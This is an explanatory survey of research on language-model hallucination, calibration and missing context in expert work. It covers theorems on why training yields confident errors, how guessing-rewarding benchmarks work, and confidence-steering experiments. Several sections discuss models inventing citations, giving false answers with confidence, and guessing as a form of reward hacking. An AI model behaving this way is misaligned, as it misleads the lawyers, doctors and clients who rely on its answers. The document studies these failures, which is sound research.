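# Hallucination, false confidence and missing context as limits on expert-level AI

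## What counts as a hallucination, a calibrated answer and missing context

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text in reply to a written request. Lawyers, doctors, consultants and programmers now use them to answer technical questions and draft documents that a professional would otherwise have written. Three faults limit how far anyone can rely on that work. Models sometimes make up facts or sources, which researchers call hallucination. They often present errors in the same assured tone as truths, which is false confidence. They also often work with missing context, meaning they lack facts about the client, patient or organisation that anyone doing the job would know or find out. Each fault needs its own test and remedy, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion in the research.

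### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a true claim has twenty natural phrasings, its probability is spread over all twenty.

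Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that text is labelled true or false, and the model receives only examples of fluent language. In post-training, the model writes answers, people or programs grade them, and the algorithm makes highly graded kinds of answer more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that most graders reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

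A model may also receive documents along with the question. The user can paste them in, or software can fetch them through a web search or from a database, which is called retrieval. The answer then draws on both what the model learned in training and the documents, and it can misstate either.

### Hallucination and its forms

A hallucination, in the broad sense that suits professional work, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposed to be based on. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the other two chatbots were also wrong. ChatGPT's answer is a credible title for a thesis in that field, so a reader could not tell from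 the wording that it was false.

A fabrication is a hallucination in which a model makes something up, such as a court case, a quotation or a piece of software. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers with citations, gives the example of an instruction to install "pandas-pro", a nonexistent package with a name similar to that of a popular real one. A reader can catch a fabrication by searching for the thing and not finding it.

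A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch. In another example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the statement that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, which is nearly the opposite. Fan and colleagues check whether each claim's reference exists and whether its content supports the claim, and they count a failure on either check as a hallucination. A claim that passes both has grounding. The second check requires reading the source, and it is necessary because genuine citations quite often accompany false content.

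A model can also contradict a document the user has supplied. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because a checker can detect it using the input alone. The input neither supports nor refutes an extrinsic hallucination, so a checker has to consult other sources.

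*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with a document the model was given, even if the answer is true. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. This is out of date, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, although it is true. Kalai and colleagues, who define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, would have to count the Tokyo answer. The narrower definition in *HalluLens* is useful to developers because the two kinds of error have different remedies. Newer documents correct outdated facts, while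 abstention (declining to answer) prevents invented ones. The distinction hardly matters to a client, because an outdated filing deadline does the same damage as an invented one.

Omission and faulty reasoning are also distinct failures, though researchers disagree about how to classify them. A hospital discharge letter can omit a warning about side effects even if every sentence in it is true. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians record omissions, factual errors, contradictions and hallucinations separately. Faulty reasoning starts from sound facts and draws a wrong conclusion. Fan and colleagues class a model's output of 1+1=3 as faulty reasoning, not hallucination, but Cossio counts arithmetic errors as hallucinations, along with some omissions of crucial details from a supplied document. The review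 *Large language models in emergency medicine education* extends the term to output that is merely "incomplete" or "locally inappropriate". With a definition that wide, a hospital can't tell from a hallucination rate whether the model made up a drug or left one out.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word for confident errors, because an answer hedged with "I am not sure" at least prompts the reader to check. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed doubt, and four had done so in their own work.

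Kim and colleagues sort confident errors by rewording the question. If some rewording produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no rewording works, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably needs outside information. This is a sensible way to choose a remedy, but the labelling rule leaves a question out of the hallucination count when no rewording produces the right answer and at least one produces an expression of doubt, even if the original answer was confident. A user who asked only once would have received that confident answer. It seems cleaner to record separately whether an answer is wrong and how confidently it was given.

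### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, just as it should rain on 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three signs of a model's confidence: the token probabilities, a figure the model gives when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree. Most users see only the text, so only the last two matter to them.

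A model shows false confidence if, for example, it gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and only six are right. There are two common ways to measure this.

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here all ten answers fall into one bin, so the error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30.

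The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The six right answers each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four wrong ones each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Nearly all of that comes from the four confident errors. Lower is better on both measures.

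The table sets this case beside some others.

| Answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Six of ten right, all at 90% confidence | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Six of ten right, all at 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Six of ten right, those six at 90% and the four wrong ones at 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Random guesses on four-choice questions, a quarter right, all at 25% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Nine of ten right, all at 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

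The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which four answers to distrust. The third row has a worse calibration error but is far more useful, because the model gives its wrong answers low confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, while expected calibration error penalises only poor calibration.

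Neither measure shows how accurate a model is. The fourth row is the baseline in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence. It is calibrated even though it has no information about the answers. It even gets a better Brier score than the model in the second row, which is right more than twice as often, because the penalty for a wrong answer at 25% confidence is small. The last row shows the reverse, an accurate model that is overconfident. It reports the same confidence for its one error as for its nine correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that two models right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. They credit the difference to calibration, which slightly overstates its role, because a model with the same accuracy that reported 90% confidence in every answer would also be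 calibrated without flagging any errors.

All such figures call for some caution. Expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Calibration also describes many answers together, and ten is a small sample, although a model whose answers each had a 90% chance of being right would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty sets of ten. The bigger difficulty for professional work is that both measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is rarely possible for a legal memorandum or a treatment plan.

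### Situational context

Situational context means the facts about a client, patient, organisation or purpose that determine what a good answer is. Doctors called failures to consider it "contextual errors" well before language models arrived. In *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, a 2010 release from the University of Illinois at Chicago, the physician Saul Weiner describes such errors with the following case.

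A patient with poorly controlled asthma mentions that things have been tough since losing a job. The standard response to the symptoms is to increase the medication, which is right if the patient has insurance through a spouse. But the patient may have lost insurance along with the job and now be taking an expensive drug every other day to make it last. More of a drug the patient cannot afford will not help, so the right plan in that case is a cheaper generic or a referral to an assistance programme, even though the diagnosis and the guideline are the same.

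A model that recommended the increase to the second patient would not have hallucinated, because it could cite a real guideline that supports the advice for poorly controlled asthma. A calibration test might not expose the problem either. If the increase suits eight in ten patients with these symptoms, a model that recommends it with 80% confidence is well calibrated, even though it has done nothing to find out whether the increase suits this patient.

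In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to medical AI, where a contextual error is an output that looks appropriate given the medical record but rests on missing or misunderstood context. They trace such errors partly to models being trained in one hospital or population and used in another, and partly to training on general literature and exam-style questions. The missing context may be about the hospital rather than the patient, since a hospital's protocols or list of approved drugs can make generally sound advice wrong there.

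The same problem is common in law. California Courts' *Deadlines to sue someone* gives two years as the usual limit for a personal injury suit, but whether that is safe advice for someone hurt by a bus depends on who owned it. If the city did, the injured person must normally first file a claim with the agency within six months, according to California Courts' *Ask a government agency to pay you by a deadline*.

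Sometimes the model overlooks a decisive fact, or a hint of it, that is in the material, as with the remark about the job. When the fact is nowhere in the material, Kalai and colleagues call it latent context and leave it outside their theory, since nobody can judge the error from the question and answer alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify uncertainty from an under-specified question as irreducible and recommend abstention. In a consultation, abstaining gives up too early, because one question to the patient would often settle the matter. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, break good practice into steps: notice the clue, ask about it, learn the underlying fact, and change the plan to fit.

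Human experts often fall short of this. In the study behind the asthma case, *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver sent actors posing as patients to practising physicians. The physicians produced error-free plans in 73% of the straightforward visits but in 22% of those that turned on the patient's circumstances. The professions still expect their members to meet this standard. For lawyers, the comment to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* describes competent work as including inquiry into both the facts and the law of a matter. Likewise, under OpenAI's published guidelines, it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. To do trustworthy expert work, a person or model must be right, signal any doubt, and find out or ask for what the situation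 requires.

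## Theoretical arguments for why training produces confident errors

In the best-known explanation of invented facts, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests developers care about reward guessing. The pretraining claim is a theorem, but the post-training claim combines a very short proof with a view of how AI developers behave, and that view is much easier to dispute.

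### From judging statements to writing them

Pretraining teaches a language model to match the probabilities of ordinary language. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this well will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, even if all its training text is true. They show this by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A program could avoid errors by repeating random passages from its training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be bad at matching ordinary language.

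Suppose that every plausible statement is either valid (the set V) or an error (the set E), and that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains plenty of mistakes, which should only make matters worse. Now imagine an exam in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random errors from E. The model sits the exam indirectly. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the examiner treats that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The inequality is then:

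err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of exam statements the model misjudges ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small wherever there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in the training source.

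The proof starts from the fact that half the exam consists of valid statements and half of errors. Twice the exam error rate therefore equals the share of valid text the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all errors writes those errors at least 10% of the time. If it also rejects 30% of valid text, then about 30% of what it writes, within δ, consists of statements it would reject. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, which is very little. The other rejected statements are errors, and they are different from the accepted ones. The model therefore errs at least 40% of the time, minus the small corrections |V|/|E| and δ.

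The bound can be tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges all the valid exam statements and none of the errors, so its exam error rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

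If the same model always answers "I don't know" and that reply counts as valid, it never errs, so the bound must be zero or below. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in this training text, which makes δ equal to 1 and the right-hand side slightly negative. Abstention is therefore compatible with the theorem, but only for a model that departs from its training text.

Pretraining reduces such departures. If statements above the threshold made up 70% of real text but only 60% of what the model writes, raising all their probabilities slightly would improve the model's predictions, so further training would raise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss under that kind of change, so it should be near zero once training has settled. As evidence, they reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where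 the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made it less so.

The inequality is useful because statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. One cause is a model that is badly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Other causes include mistakes in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Better models and cleaner text can help with several of these, but not with a fact that follows no pattern and is missing from the training text.

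### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows rules, so a model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow none, and knowing a million of them is no help with the next. For facts of this kind Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training data, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N.

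Counting the facts a model has seen helps estimate how many it has not seen, even though it could memorise the ones it has. If one statement is removed at random from the training data and used as the next question, the remaining data contain the answer unless that statement was the only one of its kind. The probability that it was the only one is sr. Alan Turing's estimator for the probability of unseen events also uses the number of items seen exactly once.

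If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday the text never gave. A model that names a date anyway will be wrong on 364 out of 365 of those questions. Its error rate over all birthday questions will be about 20%, even if it has memorised every date it saw.

Kalai and colleagues express this as an error rate of "at least 20%", but the corrections lower the guaranteed figure. With δ at zero, the formula gives 18.0% for 100 million birthday statements, 7.7% for a million, and no guarantee for ten thousand, because the term with √N then outweighs the rest. A matching result shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, at most 20.1% for 100 million statements. For large collections of text, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error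 rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Imagine a text with 1,000 birthday statements, 800 of them about Einstein and one each about 200 other people. The singleton rate is 20%, even though all but one of the people appear only once. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The error rate would be close to zero for someone who asked only about Einstein and far above 20% for someone who asked only about obscure people. This matters for expert work because specialists ask about rare things more often than most users do.

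### Why a calibrated model "must" hallucinate

The bound on once-seen facts has an earlier version. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by n, the number of documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that none contains a falsehood, and that the facts are arbitrary, so none can be worked out from the others. It also needs a regularity condition, which prevents any unseen statement from being much more likely than the rest. The model writes without a prompt and cannot write "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstentions.

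In this theorem, calibration means that the model produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural language. In the usual sense, it means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" about every unseen birthday can be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense and still fail the theorem's condition badly, because people rarely decline to name a date in ordinary documents. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the usual view of calibration as a virtue, and it gives no reason to think that honest statements of confidence cause hallucination.

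Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. They note that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, as one would expect from the inequality. They also exclude two kinds of error that matter greatly to professionals.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain why models invent references. It predicts errors about facts that appear only once in the training text, but most published articles appear many times, on their authors' websites, in indexes and in other articles' bibliographies. The same is probably true of court judgments, at least those that later judgments cite. Models became notorious for inventing both, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model has to store much else besides titles. If so, a larger model or a database lookup should help, and these errors would be easier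 to fix than invented birthdays.

The other kind of error is misreporting a document the user has supplied. A checker can compare the answer with the document and discard the answer if the two disagree, so Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur. That is encouraging for a lawyer who wants a contract summarised, but it doesn't show that any particular product does this check.

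### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function f. A model learns from examples of questions with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has seen, its answer to at least one question still differs from f's.

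They use Cantor's diagonal argument to prove that every model hallucinates with respect to some f. The following table shows the argument for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answers | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses each entry on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, and the list can include every stage of every model's training. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data, a better architecture or a cleverer prompt doesn't prevent this, because each improved model is another row of the table.

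The proof's weakness is that it fixes the models first and then chooses correct answers that contradict them. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which the model errs, but not that the model errs about law or medicine in the actual world. The same reasoning would apply to any computer program that tried to learn every computable function from examples, which a legal assistant does not need to do.

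Xu and colleagues draw conclusions about the real world from their argument. They list problems that should cause trouble for existing models because the answers take too long to compute, such as listing every string of a given length. For some of these, including satisfiability in logic, the argument depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. They also conclude from the general theorem that models without outside aids cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but the theorem only weakly supports it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. Most errors in practice are on such problems, like recalling a drug dose or a filing deadline, which takes very little computation.

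*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects that even infinitely many errors can be too rare to matter. Suppose that users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many, but a user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

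Read literally, the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer. But Xu and colleagues treat refusals separately in their discussion and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their result applies once a model answers some question outside its training data. They also accept that the theorem does not cover a model that can use a database or search engine, because such a model gets information about f from sources other than training examples.

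Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to anything neither can handle. It could correctly give the chemical symbol for gold as Au and the sum of 3 and 8 as 11, and it would never hallucinate as long as the database was correct. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but such a system would be of little use to a professional. The practical difficulty is to build a system that answers a wide range of hard questions and still declines the ones it would get wrong.

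### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Post-training is the natural place to teach a model to decline to answer. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said there is no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so because developers want their models to do well on tests that mark abstentions as failures.

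Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has probability c of being right, guessing has an expected score of c. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever c is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues state that when a model is unsure which answers the marker will accept, abstaining is never its best response, whatever its beliefs.

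"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A model that never hallucinated and always admitted doubt would score lower on most of these tests than an otherwise identical model that guessed. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because a model still scores best by guessing when its search turns up nothing conclusive.

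The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let the penalty be k points. An answer with probability c of being right now has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · k

Abstaining still scores zero. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the expected score should be exactly zero at c = t. Setting t − (1 − t) · k = 0 gives k = t/(1 − t). This t is the confidence threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

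| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have done it, and some AI tests already do. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the question itself state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are each best under some unstated penalty, and no ranking can be fair to both. With a stated threshold, a single model can do well at every level by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check for it by measuring how accuracy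 and errors change as the threshold rises.

The second proposal is to add the penalties to the main tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test has little influence if doing well on it can lower a model's scores on hundreds of accuracy tests.

Kalai and colleagues give figures in OpenAI's article on the paper that show how much the marking can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher, at −4 against −51. Both scores are negative, so under that penalty either model would have done better to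 abstain on every question. These scores are only recalculated from the existing answers, and a model given instructions about the penalty might have answered differently.

The proof compares answering with abstaining, and doesn't consider how confident an answer sounds. A marker who checks only the date would give full marks to "10 September, but I'm really not sure", so right-or-wrong marking is a better explanation for why a model guesses than for why the guess sounds certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a more direct explanation for the certainty. In much post-training, a reward model (a program that predicts which answers people will like) scores the answers, and it learns from human raters who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Language models acting as judges can also mark a fluent falsehood as correct. If this is right, raters create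 some of the pressure towards false confidence, which new rules for public tests would not remove.

### Would different marking change what developers build?

The main objection to the proposal is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts the mathematics and agrees that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucination, but sees their effect on users as the problem. Xing argues that people want confident answers to any question, so a company selling to them has little reason to offer uncertain ones. Estimating a model's uncertainty also costs more than producing a quick guess, because it takes more computation. Cheaper chips would lower both costs, but estimating uncertainty would remain more expensive.

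Kalai and colleagues argue that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. This shows that some doubt takes little computation to detect, but not that the same is true of judging a plausible legal argument, which is more like the case of the model that knows a little Māori.

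The proposal is more flexible than Xing's objection about demand suggests. Vempala, in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, describes the threshold as a setting that can change with the context. The same model could use a low threshold in a general chatbot and a high one in a hospital system. Professional buyers may also have different preferences from the public. A law firm that has to answer to a judge for an invented case has good reason to prefer "I could not find one". Xing's argument is strongest for free consumer products and weaker for the expert uses where errors do the most harm.

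The SimpleQA figures are a problem for both sides. OpenAI built a model that scored two points lower on accuracy than another of its small models but made about a third as many errors, at a time when, by OpenAI's own account, accuracy-only scoreboards still dominated. Evidently neither the scoreboards nor commercial pressure forced OpenAI to keep building models that guess. But this is only one comparison on a test of obscure facts, and the figures don't show how customers reacted to the extra abstentions.

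There is also a scientific objection that the theory conflates two causes. A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall the real one, or because training has rewarded it for producing something. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them experimentally. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about the same in both cases but the honest reply is different, so a difference in behaviour would provide evidence about incentives. The study presents this as complementing the theory, not correcting it.

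Other researchers have used the incentive argument to develop remedies. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage abstention without altering the underlying model, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives credit for "I don't know" during training. If such methods work, they support the view that incentives matter, but they would not show that public leaderboards are the incentive at fault. That is a claim about what developers respond to, which the mathematics can't settle. Kalai and colleagues still centre their case on how models are scored. The title of their *Nature* article, as given in Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, names only evaluation as the incentive.

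### Why the theory gives no error rate for deployed systems

None of these results predicts how often a lawyer or doctor will get a wrong answer from a current product. The bound on once-seen facts comes closest, because it includes a number that someone could in principle count. But it applies to pretrained models with a δ near zero, and post-training changes δ in the products people use. A large enough δ removes the lower bound. Post-training that rewards guessing could also push errors well above the bound. The theory is consistent with both the 26% error rate of one OpenAI model on SimpleQA and the 75% error rate of another.

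The singleton rate would be hard to apply even to a pretrained model. It requires counting how often each fact appears in the training data, however it is worded, and the questions must come in the same mix as in the training text, which a tax adviser's questions don't. Search further weakens the link between the singleton rate and the model's errors, because the answers then also depend on what the search finds.

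Kalai and colleagues also count errors in a way that suits short answers. They treat a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty. They acknowledge that their framework ignores how serious an error is. A ten-page memorandum that misspells a name would count the same as one that relies on an overturned judgment, which could lose a case.

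## Whether models know when they are wrong and can be trained to say so

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs an internal signal that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Experiments show that such a signal exists and affects whether a model answers. But it is weaker than the word "know" suggests, which limits what training and prompting can do with it.

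### Confidence signals and how models use them

Kadavath and colleagues set the pattern for this research in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence, a measure researchers now call P(True). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and GPT-4 was also well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Both findings concern what a researcher can read from a model's probabilities, and don't establish whether a model's choice to answer or abstain depends on its confidence.

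Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in four phases on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the model had to pick an answer, and they measured its confidence in two ways. Computed confidence is the probability the model gave to the option it picked. These probabilities were badly calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them with a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. For verbal confidence, they showed the model its own answer in a separate request and asked for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

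In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain and was warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its computed confidence from the first phase predicted which ones, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording, or of the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

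Allowing GPT-4o to abstain made the answers it did give only slightly more accurate. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Abstaining therefore removed 33.7 percentage points of correct answers and 22.9 points of errors, and the net score (right minus wrong) fell from 27 to 17. This is worthwhile only if avoiding an error matters more than about 1.5 times as much as getting an answer right.

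In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues altered the signal directly in Gemma. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, then subtracted the second average from the first. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention. Adding a small multiple of the difference to its internal numbers cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

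This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention and isn't just correlated with it. However, "high confidence" here meant a wide gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly encode a leaning against the abstain option. That would make the result less surprising.

The same experiment shows that the signal only weakly tracks whether an answer is correct. At its most cautious, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At its least cautious, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The additional answers must have been right about 51% of the time, only slightly less often than the answers it gave when most cautious.

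The fourth phase told each model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. At a computed confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would start abstaining once the threshold passed 80%. At that confidence, DeepSeek abstained half the time when the threshold was about 76%, Qwen at 67% and GPT-4o at 46%. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording until the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The finding that confidence governs abstention therefore applies to models that abstain often enough to study.

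### Verbal and computed confidence

Most users can't see a model's probabilities, so the quality of its verbal rating matters. The table gives Kumaran and colleagues' results for both measures. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 80B |
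|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, verbal, raw | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Calibration error, verbal, recalibrated | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error, computed, raw | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Calibration error, computed, recalibrated | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Separation, verbal | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Separation, computed | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

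The study's main comparison is between raw verbal confidence, which has a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, and recalibrated computed confidence, which has an error of 0.03 to 0.11. Recalibrating only one of the two makes verbal confidence look much worse than it is. Before recalibration, computed confidence has the larger error in three of the four models, and when both are recalibrated, verbal confidence has the smaller error in all four.

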